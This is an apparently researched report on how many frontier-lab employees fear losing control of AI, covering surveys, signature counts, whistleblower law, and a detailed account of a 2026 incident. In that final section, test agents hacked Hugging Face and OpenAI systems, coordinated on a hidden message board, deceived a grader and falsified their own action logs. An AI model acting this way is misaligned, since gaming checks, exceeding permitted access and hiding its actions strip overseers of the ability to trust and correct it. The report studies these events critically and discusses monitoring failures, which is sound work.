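Even critics such as Seymour accept that the lab researchers who warn about extinction mean what they say, but that doesn't tell us how many of them there are. The best way to find out would be to ask all the staff of every frontier lab, anonymously, how likely they think it is that people will lose control of AI, but nobody appears to have published such a survey. The existing evidence consists of older surveys of AI researchers in general, a large survey of Anthropic's staff on a different subject, a list of signatures, and interviews with unnamed people.

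### Surveys of AI researchers in general

The most quoted figures come from AI Impacts, a research group that surveys people who have published at the main machine-learning conferences. Its 2022 survey received 738 replies, a response rate of about 17%. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power for humanity. When AI Impacts asked about the same outcome resulting from people's inability to control advanced AI, the median was 10%. Nolan cited both figures four years later, when Coxon resigned.

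The median estimate was 10% for humanity dying out because it couldn't control AI, but 5% for AI causing humanity to die out at all. The first should be no higher than the second, which includes it. AI Impacts put the two questions to different random groups, so no single respondent had to be inconsistent. But unless the gap was due to chance, mentioning control doubled the median, which suggests that many respondents had no settled probability in mind.

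AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2023 and received 2,778 replies, a response rate of about 15%. The medians were still 5% and 10%. Depending on the question's wording, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

These surveys are a good record of what the wider field thought at the time, but poor evidence about lab insiders in 2026, because most respondents worked outside the frontier labs. A university researcher who studies medical imaging knows little more about what OpenAI is training than any other well-informed outsider. The low response rates could also have biased the medians upward, if worried researchers were keener to reply, or downward, if they were tired of the subject.

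### What Anthropic asked its staff

*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared how capable 1,334 Anthropic staff and 10,980 US adults expected AI to become, rather than how worried they were about losing control of it. Among the staff, 91% expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public. Over half of the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of US workers.

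Anthropic didn't ask about control in its survey. The survey covered five topics, according to a detailed Korean summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (박정환, 2026): what AI will be able to do, how widely people will adopt it, how autonomously it will work, how much time it will save, and whether people who lose their jobs will find new ones. Autonomy is the closest of these to control, but an agent could work alone for a week and still stop when told to, and the survey includes autonomy as a factor in AI's economic effect.

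Nearly everyone who answered the survey agreed that AI is becoming more capable very fast, which is the first step in the argument for stopping. But the answers don't show how worried they are, because someone eager for AI to cure cancer would give the same answers as someone deeply worried about AI.

The 91% covers only the employees who replied, so the share across the whole company could be quite different. Mowshowitz reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* that LinkedIn listed 5,567 Anthropic employees that summer. If that number is about right, roughly 24% of the company replied. If everyone else disagreed, which is very unlikely, only about 22% of all staff would expect a Nobel-level discovery by 2030.

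Members of the public could answer "don't know", while staff could only skip questions. Between 12% and 21% of the public chose "don't know", depending on the question, and the researchers left those answers out. The staff replies date from 9–12 August, before Coxon's thread. When the pollster asked 7,613 US adults again in late September, the share who expected a Nobel-level discovery had risen from 39% to 44%, so staff opinion may have moved as well.

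Sacher and colleagues found that in both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. So the staff seem to expect more disruption because they have seen more of AI and expect it to be more capable, not because they are gloomier by temperament. Zhou (2026) notes in *How AI Is Reshaping Work* that by August, agents at Anthropic were logging six times as many working hours as its employees. Insiders might also be more afraid of losing control because they expect more from the technology, but the survey can't confirm this.

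A survey about losing control of AI would also have to be anonymous. Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey*, a staff questionnaire from 2025, begins by asking for the respondent's name, which is harmless in a study of how people use AI at work. But an employee who thought the company was endangering everyone might not want to say so on a form with their name on it.

### Dividing up the signatures

The July statement, in which lab employees asked for tools to slow AI development, provides the largest public count of insiders. On the evening it came out, Andrew Trask, an AI researcher, tried to calculate what share of each company's staff had signed. He took staff numbers from LinkedIn and found the signers by searching the statement's website for each company's name. Mowshowitz reproduces his figures.

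| Company | Staff on LinkedIn | Signatures | Share of staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 5,567 | 546 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 10,473 | 350 | 3.3% |
| Google and DeepMind | 10,219 | 199 | 1.9% |
| All three | 26,259 | 1,095 | 4.2% |

By this count, about one employee in 24 had signed. The figure for Google is the least reliable because it is based on a staff of 10,219, while the whole company employs well over 100,000 people. In akrolsmir's copy of the list, most of the Google signers give their employer only as Google, and one works on the media business of Google Cloud. Google's signers make up less than 0.2% of all its employees.

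Some readers might want to count only AI researchers, since labs also employ lawyers, recruiters and salespeople, who may know no more about alignment than the general public. LinkedIn's totals don't separate out the researchers, so estimating their number requires an assumption.

The 546 signers include an Anthropic recruiter, an account executive who sells to the public sector, and the company's head of small and medium-sized business, so not all of them were researchers. If a third of Anthropic's staff do research, which is 1,856 people, the share of the company's researchers who signed would be 29% if all the signers were researchers and 15% if half were. If only a fifth of the staff do research, the share would be 49% if all the signers were researchers.

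The 546 signatures could therefore represent a tenth of Anthropic's staff, a seventh of its researchers or nearly half of its researchers. The list of names doesn't show which is right, because many of the Anthropic signers give no job title or call themselves a "Member of Technical Staff".

None of these shares measures how worried employees are, since a very worried employee might refuse to sign because the request is too weak, and one who is not very worried might sign because having the option to slow down seems prudent. The signers include Evan Hubinger; Jacob Coxon, who quit six weeks later; and Joshua Achiam of OpenAI, who had said that putting the odds of extinction at 5–10% or more was not clear thinking.

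The Decoder made the same point, using comments that 70 of the signers had left by the end of the first day. Micah Carroll of OpenAI wrote that the world may soon urgently want an international slowdown "or an indefinite ban on AI development". A colleague who posts as viemccoy signed the same statement but wrote, "I'm not in favor of stopping". The signatures therefore don't establish Mowshowitz's conclusion that many lab employees are "terrified" of what might happen next. Some signers clearly are, while others have endorsed a precaution that OpenAI and Anthropic had both endorsed as companies.

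Anthropic's share is three times OpenAI's, which could mean that its staff are more worried, that the statement circulated more widely there, or that people found it easier to sign once their chief executive had. Mowshowitz observes that far more than 4% of the biggest names signed. That fits Samuel Marks's claim that senior employees are more concerned, but Mowshowitz also thinks the organisers focused on senior people.

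### More than two dozen unnamed sources

*AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026), published in Axios on November 24, reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. The story is based on more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates inside the two companies.

These sources said the unreleased models were far more powerful than the public ones and had proved difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. One researcher said that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully", and that many existing safety schemes would then stop working.

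The companies were debating whether to stop releasing frontier models to the public and keep them for internal use. Outsiders might still get some of the benefit through products for business, science or mathematics. People were also debating whether to train new models at all.

Researchers had no technical solution for controlling the most advanced models, and insiders disagreed about whether they would find one. Some thought the problem was fixable, so a model too dangerous to release now might be safe enough after more work. Others weren't convinced and said the companies should stop training new models entirely. Mills doesn't say how many were on each side. The headline describes the models as "too powerful to ever release", which probably only the second group would accept.

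OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", that the company's responsibility starts in training, and that it may hold back "even when it costs us". The spokesperson cited the delay in pretraining a recent model as an example. In the replies Axios printed, neither company denied that its staff were worried.

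Anthropic's reply is also a good objection to keeping models in-house. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were running on unreleased models. Withholding a model from the public keeps it away from criminals, but it doesn't stop the model from escaping during a test or the company from using it to build the next one. People who fear misuse have good reason to want the strongest models kept inside the labs, but this does much less for people who fear loss of control, who might prefer that the labs not train such models at all.

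Mills's story draws on more than two dozen sources, which is strong evidence that the debate was taking place but much weaker support for the word "many". Some of the sources Mills quotes were outside the companies, and even 25 employees would have been 0.16% of the 16,040 people LinkedIn listed at the two companies in July. The sources could report that their colleagues were worried, but nobody had counted how many were. Mills could not sample the staff at random and presumably heard mostly from people who wanted to talk.

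The story also seems to conflict with Marks's claim about senior employees. Multiple employees of frontier companies told Mills that executives had become out of touch with how severe the risks were. Marks may have been thinking of senior researchers, while Mills's sources were thinking of the people who run the business. Executives might also be as worried as anyone but not act like it, so their employees might not be able to tell.

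The November story was the latest of several in which Axios described growing alarm. In August, Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* quoted Dan Shipper as saying there was "a lot of real concern internally" among researchers, because the problem behind the Hugging Face attack was apparently more widespread than they had first thought. Shipper runs a company called Every, not an AI lab, so his account was an outsider's. In September, Axios drew on conversations with dozens of people inside the two companies. The later reports had better-placed sources than the first, and together they suggest that worry grew during the autumn. But all of them came from Axios, which may have talked to some of the same people each time.

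### Why 10% and 5% answer different questions

Even a count of the worried insiders would not show how worried they are. Hubinger's estimate of a greater than 10% chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade is one of the few numbers attached to a named insider. It can't be validly compared with either the 10% or the 5% median in the AI Impacts figures. Nolan described the 10% median as close to Hubinger's estimate, and someone who used the 5% median instead might conclude that Hubinger was twice as worried as a typical researcher.

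A median does not show how widely the answers vary. Suppose nine researchers give 0%, 0%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 30% and 50%. The median is 5%, but the average is about 13%, and four of the nine are at 10% or higher. Hubinger could have been one of those four without changing the median. The real spread is at least this wide. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whom Mowshowitz quotes, says experts disagree over whether the chance that AI destroys civilisation is 2–20% or more than 90%.

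The two numbers also refer to different events. Hubinger was talking about the death of every human, while AI Impacts also included outcomes in which people survive but permanently lose their power. Someone who gave a 4% chance to the first and a further 8% to people surviving without power would answer 4% on Hubinger's definition and 12% on AI Impacts'. The 2022 respondents answered before ChatGPT existed, while Hubinger had seen agents break into another company.

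The biggest difference is the deadline. Hubinger gave ten years. The 2022 question had no time limit, and when AI Impacts added a version limited to the next 100 years in 2023, the median was again 5%. To compare a decade with a century, we need to know how the danger is spread over time. The simplest assumption is that it is the same every year. A 10% chance per decade then builds up over ten decades to

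$$1 - (1 - 0.10)^{10} \approx 0.65$$

or 65% for the century. Going the other way, a 5% chance over a century works out for a single decade as

$$1 - (1 - 0.05)^{1/10} \approx 0.005$$

or about 0.5%. On this assumption, Hubinger's estimate is about 20 times the survey median, not twice.

But the danger probably isn't the same every year. Hubinger is worried about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement, so he may think that most of the risk comes when it arrives and that people who survive that period will be fairly safe. He could then give almost the same number for the century as for the decade, which would make his estimate about twice the median. The ratio could therefore be anywhere from about 2 to about 20, depending on how the risk is spread over time, which neither he nor the survey respondents stated.

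Two people could agree about how dangerous superintelligence is and still give these answers. Both might think it would have a 12% chance of killing everyone whenever it arrived. One is 90% sure that it will arrive within ten years, so their estimate for the decade is about 11%. The other thinks it has a 42% chance of arriving this century but only a 10% chance of arriving in the next ten years, so their estimate is 5% for the century and about 1% for the decade. They disagree only about how fast AI will improve, and Anthropic's staff and the public also differed sharply about that.

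## Whether staff are free to say what they know

Nearly a quarter of the people who signed *Pacing the Frontier* on its first day withheld their names, as did the lab employees who spoke to Axios in November. Their contracts are part of the reason. Lab staff typically work under a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), which forbids them to reveal the company's private information. Some have also signed a non-disparagement agreement, which forbids them to criticize the company even if every fact behind the criticism is already public. A former employee bound only by an NDA can call a lab reckless but can't describe the failed test that convinced them.

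### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until May 2024, OpenAI gave departing employees a termination agreement. Kelsey Piper, a Vox reporter who saw a copy, wrote that it forbade them to criticise the company for life. Even admitting that the agreement existed would break it, according to the passage quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*.

The pressure to sign came from vested equity, the stake in the company that employees had already earned. According to a part of Piper's report that Willison reproduces, anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and later spoke out, could lose all of it. Departing employees had 60 days to sign a release of legal claims if they wanted to keep their stake. OpenAI was therefore offering them nothing new in exchange for their silence.

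One former employee declined to sign and took legal advice. OpenAI then stopped threatening to cancel his equity but told him that he might not be able to sell it. People who did not sign would "not be eligible to participate in future tender events", according to documents that Vox reviewed. A tender event is a sale that a private company arranges so that staff can turn their shares into cash. OpenAI's shares did not trade on an exchange, so someone excluded from these sales could own valuable shares and be unable to sell them.

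Daniel Kokotajlo, an OpenAI researcher, refused to sign. He had quit by mid-April 2024 because he no longer trusted the company to "behave responsibly around the time of AGI". *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) puts his vested equity at nearly $2 million, and *OpenAI Exodus* reports that it made up 85% of his family's net worth. If both figures are right, losing it would have left the family with about $350,000. Even after refusing, he was not fully free to speak, because he was still under a confidentiality agreement.

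William Saunders, who had worked on OpenAI's team for controlling superintelligence, resigned that February and answered "no comment" when asked why. Because the agreement also barred people from mentioning the agreement itself, outsiders could not tell whether someone who left quietly was content, discreet or afraid of losing their savings.

OpenAI backed down soon after Vox published the terms. Altman wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the provision (Getahun, *Sam Altman addresses 'potential equity cancellation' in OpenAI exit agreements*). Vox then obtained company documents bearing Altman's signature, which complicated his claim that he had not known. In a memo quoted in *OpenAI Fallout*, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested units, whether or not they had signed, and would not enforce the non-disparagement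 terms. It also promised to remove such clauses from its standard departure paperwork. Kokotajlo presumably kept his equity after all.

OpenAI never took anyone's equity, but this is weak evidence that the clause did no harm. If the threat led everyone to sign and keep quiet, the company would have had no reason to carry it out. Sayidali and colleagues credit media coverage for the reversal and say the law offered Kokotajlo little protection.

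### The "Right to Warn" letter

On 4 June 2024, 13 people published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees and two came from Google DeepMind, according to *OpenAI and Google exposed* (Crowley, 2024). Six of the 13 stayed anonymous, according to TechYes' *Former OpenAI employees say whistleblower protection on AI safety is not enough*. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter, according to SiliconANGLE's *In public letter, former OpenAI researchers urge increased transparency on AI risks* (2024).

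The signers objected to more than exit agreements. They called ordinary whistleblower protections "insufficient" because these focus on illegal activity, The Spokesman-Review reported, and nobody had yet regulated the risks they were worried about. A lab that trained a model it couldn't monitor would have broken no law, so an employee who reported it would have had little protection. They asked companies to commit to four principles:

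1. A company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or retaliate for such criticism by interfering with vested equity.
2. It will give current and former staff a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation.
3. It will support a culture of open criticism, in which staff may also take their concerns to the public as long as they protect trade secrets.
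4. It will not retaliate against staff who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

OpenAI replied that it agreed "rigorous debate is crucial". It had already promised to stop using non-disparagement clauses, a promise that covers most of the first principle.

Google took more than two years longer. Its DeepMind staff were still under a lifetime non-disparagement clause in the autumn of 2026, when Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London, resigned over Google's work for the Israeli government and the US military. She criticised the company publicly anyway. *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026) quotes her as saying that she had always been prepared for Google to fire her, but that the risk of "being sued by Google is different". The clause would also have covered criticism about losing control of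 AI, which was not part of her complaint.

DeepMind researchers petitioned their managers to remove the clause. In early November a Google executive told UK staff that the company would not enforce it against people who criticise Google after leaving. Google has also begun leaving the clause out of new contracts but has not updated the old ones, according to The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks*. The executive's promise protects staff less than deleting the clause would, because a later executive could withdraw the promise. One anonymous employee said that if the clause can't be enforced, "the reason is to basically intimidate people". Google's spokesperson said the company had always encouraged open dialogue about safety.

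Anthropic supported SB 53, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. This California law made part of the second principle compulsory. Labs have the most reason to resist the fourth principle, which would let an employee break a confidentiality agreement after deciding that every other way of raising a concern had failed.

### What California's law protects

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, has two levels of whistleblower protection, described in the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. Any employee whose contract is under California law is protected when reporting that a developer has violated SB 53. Only "covered employees", whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, are also protected when they report a catastrophic risk that breaks no law. The law leaves unclear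 exactly who counts as covered, so employees may have to report such a risk before they know whether they are protected. Early drafts included contractors, but legislators removed them, according to the San Francisco Public Press' *California’s New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*.

The California Legislature's *California Labor Code § 1107* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. The law also deals directly with loss of control. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) describes one type of incident as a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this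 and in a way that increases catastrophic risk.

Staff may report to the state attorney general, federal authorities, their managers, or others in the company with authority to investigate. No contract or company policy, including a confidentiality agreement, can lawfully prevent such a report.

Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel. According to Tech Policy Press' *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, they must update the whistleblower monthly on the investigation and share disclosures with officers and directors at least quarterly, excluding any whom the employee accuses. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue, and under the California Legislature's *SB 53 Artificial Intelligence Models Large Developers* the court can award attorney's fees if the employee wins.

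SB 53 would probably not have protected Jacob Coxon's resignation thread. He worked on pretraining, so he was probably not a covered employee. He warned about where the whole industry was heading, while the law requires a specific and substantial danger from one developer's activities. He also posted on X, which is not among the permitted recipients. Nothing suggests that Anthropic wanted to punish him, but a colleague who did the same could not rely on SB 53 for protection.

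Politics and Rights Review's *Whistleblower Protection Should Follow the Warning* (2026) objects to this limit on who can receive a protected warning, arguing that protection should depend on the warning itself. But the limit has a purpose, because an attorney general can demand documents to check a claim without publishing a lab's secrets, and readers of an online thread can't. Ganz and Koch, in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI*, also find the protections inadequate as written, but they think the state could fix this by interpreting the law generously.

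### New York, Europe and Congress

New York's RAISE Act originally had broader whistleblower protections than California's law, but the final version has none. The original covered employees, contractors, subcontractors and corporate officers, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models* confirms that the section was removed. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). It requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, but gives no new protection to employees who speak up because they think their company has hidden an incident.

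The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, which opened at the end of November 2025, lets people report suspected violations of the EU's AI Act to the EU's AI Office, anonymously and in any EU language. It is open to employees, contractors, shareholders and managers of companies that provide general-purpose AI models, according to Pingen (2026) in *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. Officials can ask follow-up questions through a secure inbox without learning who the person is.

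For the first eight months, the channel offered secrecy but no legal protection. Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* quotes the Commission's warning to users that the law did not protect them if their employer retaliated because they had broken a non-disclosure agreement. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's Whistleblower Directive has protected them against retaliation. But AIWI, an organisation that advises AI whistleblowers, says this applies to people whose contracts are under EU law. Most staff of the American labs can therefore use the channel but can't count on the Directive's protection. DeepMind's London employees are probably in the same position, since the United Kingdom has left the EU.

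The United States has no federal law specifically protecting AI whistleblowers. Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in May 2025. It would protect people who report AI security vulnerabilities or violations to Congress, the Justice Department or their boss, according to LegisLetter's *S. 1792*. Workers who faced retaliation could get their jobs back with double the lost pay. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* reports that 22 groups endorsed the bill.

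As of June 2026, the bill was still in the committee that had received it 13 months earlier. In September, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* that three other AI bills had no timetable for a vote either. This Congress ends in early January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

### Why people still keep quiet

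On 1 October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. It said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*. All three had posted regularly about AI safety in the weeks before, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026) noted.

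Korbak said OpenAI fired him over how he had communicated with METR, the outside evaluator the company had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack. In a post quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), he said talking to METR was his job. Balesni said the company no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". Wang said she had accidentally opened an executive's email, which an IT error had left available to her, and had reported it within minutes. These last two accounts come from a commentary, *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026). Its three writers include people who help AI whistleblowers and are plainly on the researchers' side.

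OpenAI replied that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but did not give more detail about what each person had done. Outsiders can't settle the dispute because the evidence they would need is information that OpenAI wants to keep confidential.

As safety researchers, the three had a better claim than Coxon to be covered employees under SB 53, but the law might not have helped them either, because its list of permitted recipients does not include outside evaluators. This gap matters for Amodei's plan to place evaluators inside labs, which depends on staff being candid with them. An employee who thinks that saying too much to an evaluator could get them fired will presumably answer only what is asked. In their letter to OpenAI's oversight groups, the three said they feared that the way the company had talked about their dismissals had already weakened its culture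 of open disagreement.

Employees who are fired after raising concerns have difficulty proving retaliation. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns. The company said she had discriminated against a male colleague, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues argue that because such a case is nearly impossible to prove, everyone still at the company will take it as a warning.

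Equity can also keep people quiet, even without a clause about criticism. Staff who resign or lose their jobs usually forfeit their unvested equity, as Coxon did when he left Anthropic. Because there are only a handful of frontier labs, a researcher with a reputation for leaking may also struggle to find similar work.

These pressures push people towards talking to reporters anonymously, and also limit what they can safely say. If only six people saw a particular test fail, anyone who describes it narrows the search for the source to those six, so a careful source will say that colleagues are frightened and leave out the test.

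### The case for confidentiality

Companies have good reasons to keep some things secret. A precise account of how an agent got out of its test environment is also a guide for the next attempt. Anyone who steals a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Labs would also have less reason to spend heavily on finding better training methods if departing staff could take those methods to rivals. California's legislators accepted part of this case and let companies redact trade secrets from their safety reports.

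Secrecy can also benefit safety research. OpenAI defended the dismissals by saying its work depends on people being able to trust each other, ABC News reported. People who study dangerous models need access to the company's most sensitive systems, and executives who expect them to leak will probably give them less access.

This is a convincing argument for keeping methods secret, but a weaker one for keeping results secret. A researcher who revealed that a lab's monitoring had missed a third of staged escape attempts would give a rival almost nothing to copy. The argument also doesn't justify non-disparagement clauses, since a confidentiality agreement already protects all the company's secrets.

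OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024. He says the company told him that a memo he had written about security was the reason he was getting "a firing and not a warning." In *OpenAI #8*, Mowshowitz argues that if this account is true, OpenAI retaliated against a whistleblower and admitted it.

### Which way the record leans

Because of non-disparagement clauses, the public record understates concern at OpenAI up to May 2024 and at DeepMind until at least November 2026. The best-known resignations over safety since May 2024, including those of Jan Leike, Mrinank Sharma and Coxon, have come from OpenAI and Anthropic. DeepMind's researchers may be less worried, but a lifetime ban on criticism would also explain their silence.

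Confidentiality hides reassuring facts as well as alarming ones, but only the company can decide which to release, so employees can't disclose a bad test result. According to Koch, OpenAI also kept at least one attack by its agents quiet for weeks, until outside investigators found it. The public record is therefore probably more favourable to the labs than what their staff know.

The opinions on the record, however, skew toward worry, because the people willing to face the consequences of speaking tend to be the most worried. These contracts are part of the reason insiders sound the alarm without giving evidence, which critics complain about. But they also make exaggeration easier, since a former employee can say that the evidence exists and that they aren't allowed to share it.

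People seem more willing to sign their names than they were, though this may only be because it is safer to agree with their bosses than to accuse them. Six of the 13 signers of the 2024 letter (46%) were anonymous, compared with 24% of those who signed *Pacing the Frontier* on its first day in 2026. The 2024 signers were accusing their employers, whereas several chief scientists and a chief executive had signed the 2026 statement.

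## Whether AI systems have already acted outside their developers' control

Insiders who warn about losing control usually can't show their evidence, but outsiders saw some in the summer of 2026, after AI agents in cybersecurity tests attacked real companies and people without being told to. Developers have therefore already lost control in the sense that a system acted outside its limits, and in one case they didn't notice for more than a week. No AI system has taken lasting power from people, and experts disagree about how much closer these incidents come to that.

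### The victim noticed first

On 16 July Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, announced that an intruder had broken into part of its systems. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), autonomous AI agents had run the whole attack over a weekend. The company had already shut them out, rebuilt the affected machines and reported the break-in to law enforcement, but it did not know whose agents they were. It had tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but their safety filters couldn't distinguish a victim's requests from an attacker's and blocked them, so it used an open-weight model instead.

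The agents belonged to OpenAI, whose technical report dates the main attack to 11–13 July. On 17 July, still unaware of its part in the break-in, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data had been affected. Two days later, an alert about odd activity in its research systems led OpenAI to start a separate investigation, and on 20 July it realised that the two companies were probably looking at the same incident. OpenAI told the public on 21 July, ten days after the attack began and five days after Hugging Face had disclosed the break-in.

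Agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, downloaded four private code repositories, and took credentials and some internal data. Hugging Face found no sign that they had tampered with the public models that other people download. Such tampering could have spread the harm much further. OpenAI also found that agents had used accounts on four other services.

In its first account, OpenAI (2026) said that its models had broken into Hugging Face to get the answers to a test of hacking ability, which they were taking with some safeguards deliberately off. It said that all the evidence suggested they were "hyperfocused" on "a rather narrow testing goal". Fortune (2026) reported on 24 July that executives at other AI companies wanted more detail, and that OpenAI had promised a technical report but given no date. The next day Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue,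 called for "radical transparency" and $100 million of computing power for building defences, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*.

### What the August investigation corrected

OpenAI then let three outsiders work on its premises for six days: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. Their findings, which METR published on 26 August as *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), changed the earlier account in two important ways.

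Most of the agents attacked Hugging Face largely to learn how the test's grader worked, so that they could fool it. An automated analysis of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour found this motive in 97. Within hours of starting to cooperate, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task in the test. But they had read a paper about the test and concluded that the grader would also check whether they had found the answer in the intended way. OpenAI had never switched on any such check, so the agents could have handed in their answers days earlier and passed.

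The scale also needs correcting. OpenAI had meant each agent to work alone, but roughly 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board between 8 and 13 July. About 700 took part in the attack. NPR spread the agents' activity over several months and described one agent leading the other 700, but METR counted less than a week of activity and identified eleven important coordinators. Agents were leaving messages months earlier, however, as OpenAI found during training in May.

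The agents worked together to study and deceive the automated grader that judged their work. This is closer to what people fear when they talk about losing control than stealing answers, a more familiar kind of cheating. Agents also developed ways to falsify the record of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts that METR examined contained falsified entries. All the entries it found were small, obvious trial runs. The agents were trying to fool the grader and only rarely wrote about hiding anything from people, but investigators would have to rely on the same records.

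Many agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and some refused to join. One agent vetoed a plan to email a real researcher for access to data, calling it social engineering, although the group was already hacking. But of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack took off, more than 90% joined. METR's search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered alerting a person, and none did.

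Daniel Kokotajlo told NPR that he had expected the agents to be more selfish and more willing to inform on each other. Some agents deliberately risked failing their own task to gather information for the rest. If agents side with each other this readily, developers can't safely assume that one AI will report another. This model may be an extreme case, though, because OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. Agents that thought about reporting also saw no obvious way to do it.

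### The warnings OpenAI already had

By late May, a team inside OpenAI had seen an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet when they shouldn't have. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to a test in which agents were communicating through a message board. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. On 4 July, the agents' activity crashed an internal service, and responders discovered that agents had gained administrator access to it. OpenAI repaired the service, unintentionally erasing the message board, and restarted the tests on 7 July. Agents had a new board running by the end of the next day.

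OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the leaders who handled the July problem did not know about the message board or understand what it meant. People saw the behaviour more than six weeks before the attack, but what they knew didn't reach anyone who acted on it, so the failure did not require an AI with a superhuman ability to deceive.

OpenAI also had software that monitored models' reasoning, but it wasn't running on these tests. The company says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before agents broke into Hugging Face. That is plausible, but OpenAI improved its monitoring after studying this attack, so the comparison makes the software look better than it should.

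OpenAI has since deactivated the model behind most of the attack and restricted access to its weights. It now isolates tests more strictly and requires monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or an evaluation. After the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. OpenAI now also rewards agents during training for stopping safely when a task is impossible. It also paused some training of its newest models.

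### The attack on OpenAI itself

From 13 to 19 July, agents also attacked OpenAI's research systems and gained full administrator control of a cluster of machines. Some of these agents were running on a different unreleased model from the same family as Astra. They regained access to a system using material that earlier agents had left behind, and they may have exposed a small part of OpenAI's internal infrastructure to the internet. OpenAI says none of this affected customers' data or its products.

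Kokotajlo and other researchers told NPR that this was "much more concerning" than the attack on Hugging Face. Presumably they were worried that an agent that controls enough of a lab's internal network might be able to interfere with the tools that developers use to train, test and monitor other models.

The public has only OpenAI's account of the attack on its infrastructure. METR's agreement with OpenAI covered the period from 26 June to 13 July and excluded the attack, the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and its plans for fixing them. OpenAI had also split the events into two periods that the agents experienced as one, since the message board METR studied was still in use after 13 July. METR saw no agent succeed in rewriting past records during the period it studied, but could not rule out that some did so later, once they had more access.

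Even within the agreed dates, the investigators depended heavily on OpenAI. The company could remove any non-public information from their report, although METR wrote that the report notes every removal important to its conclusions. The investigators could not run the main model themselves. The transcripts were so long that they left most of the reading to agents powered by GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. METR did not catch its agents lying, but was not confident that it would have noticed if they had.

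METR took no payment, but it knew that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators in, and it admitted that this affected its editing. It stands by its conclusions. OpenAI deserves some credit for handing over more than a thousand transcripts that showed its own first account was wrong.

### The British test of Mythos 5

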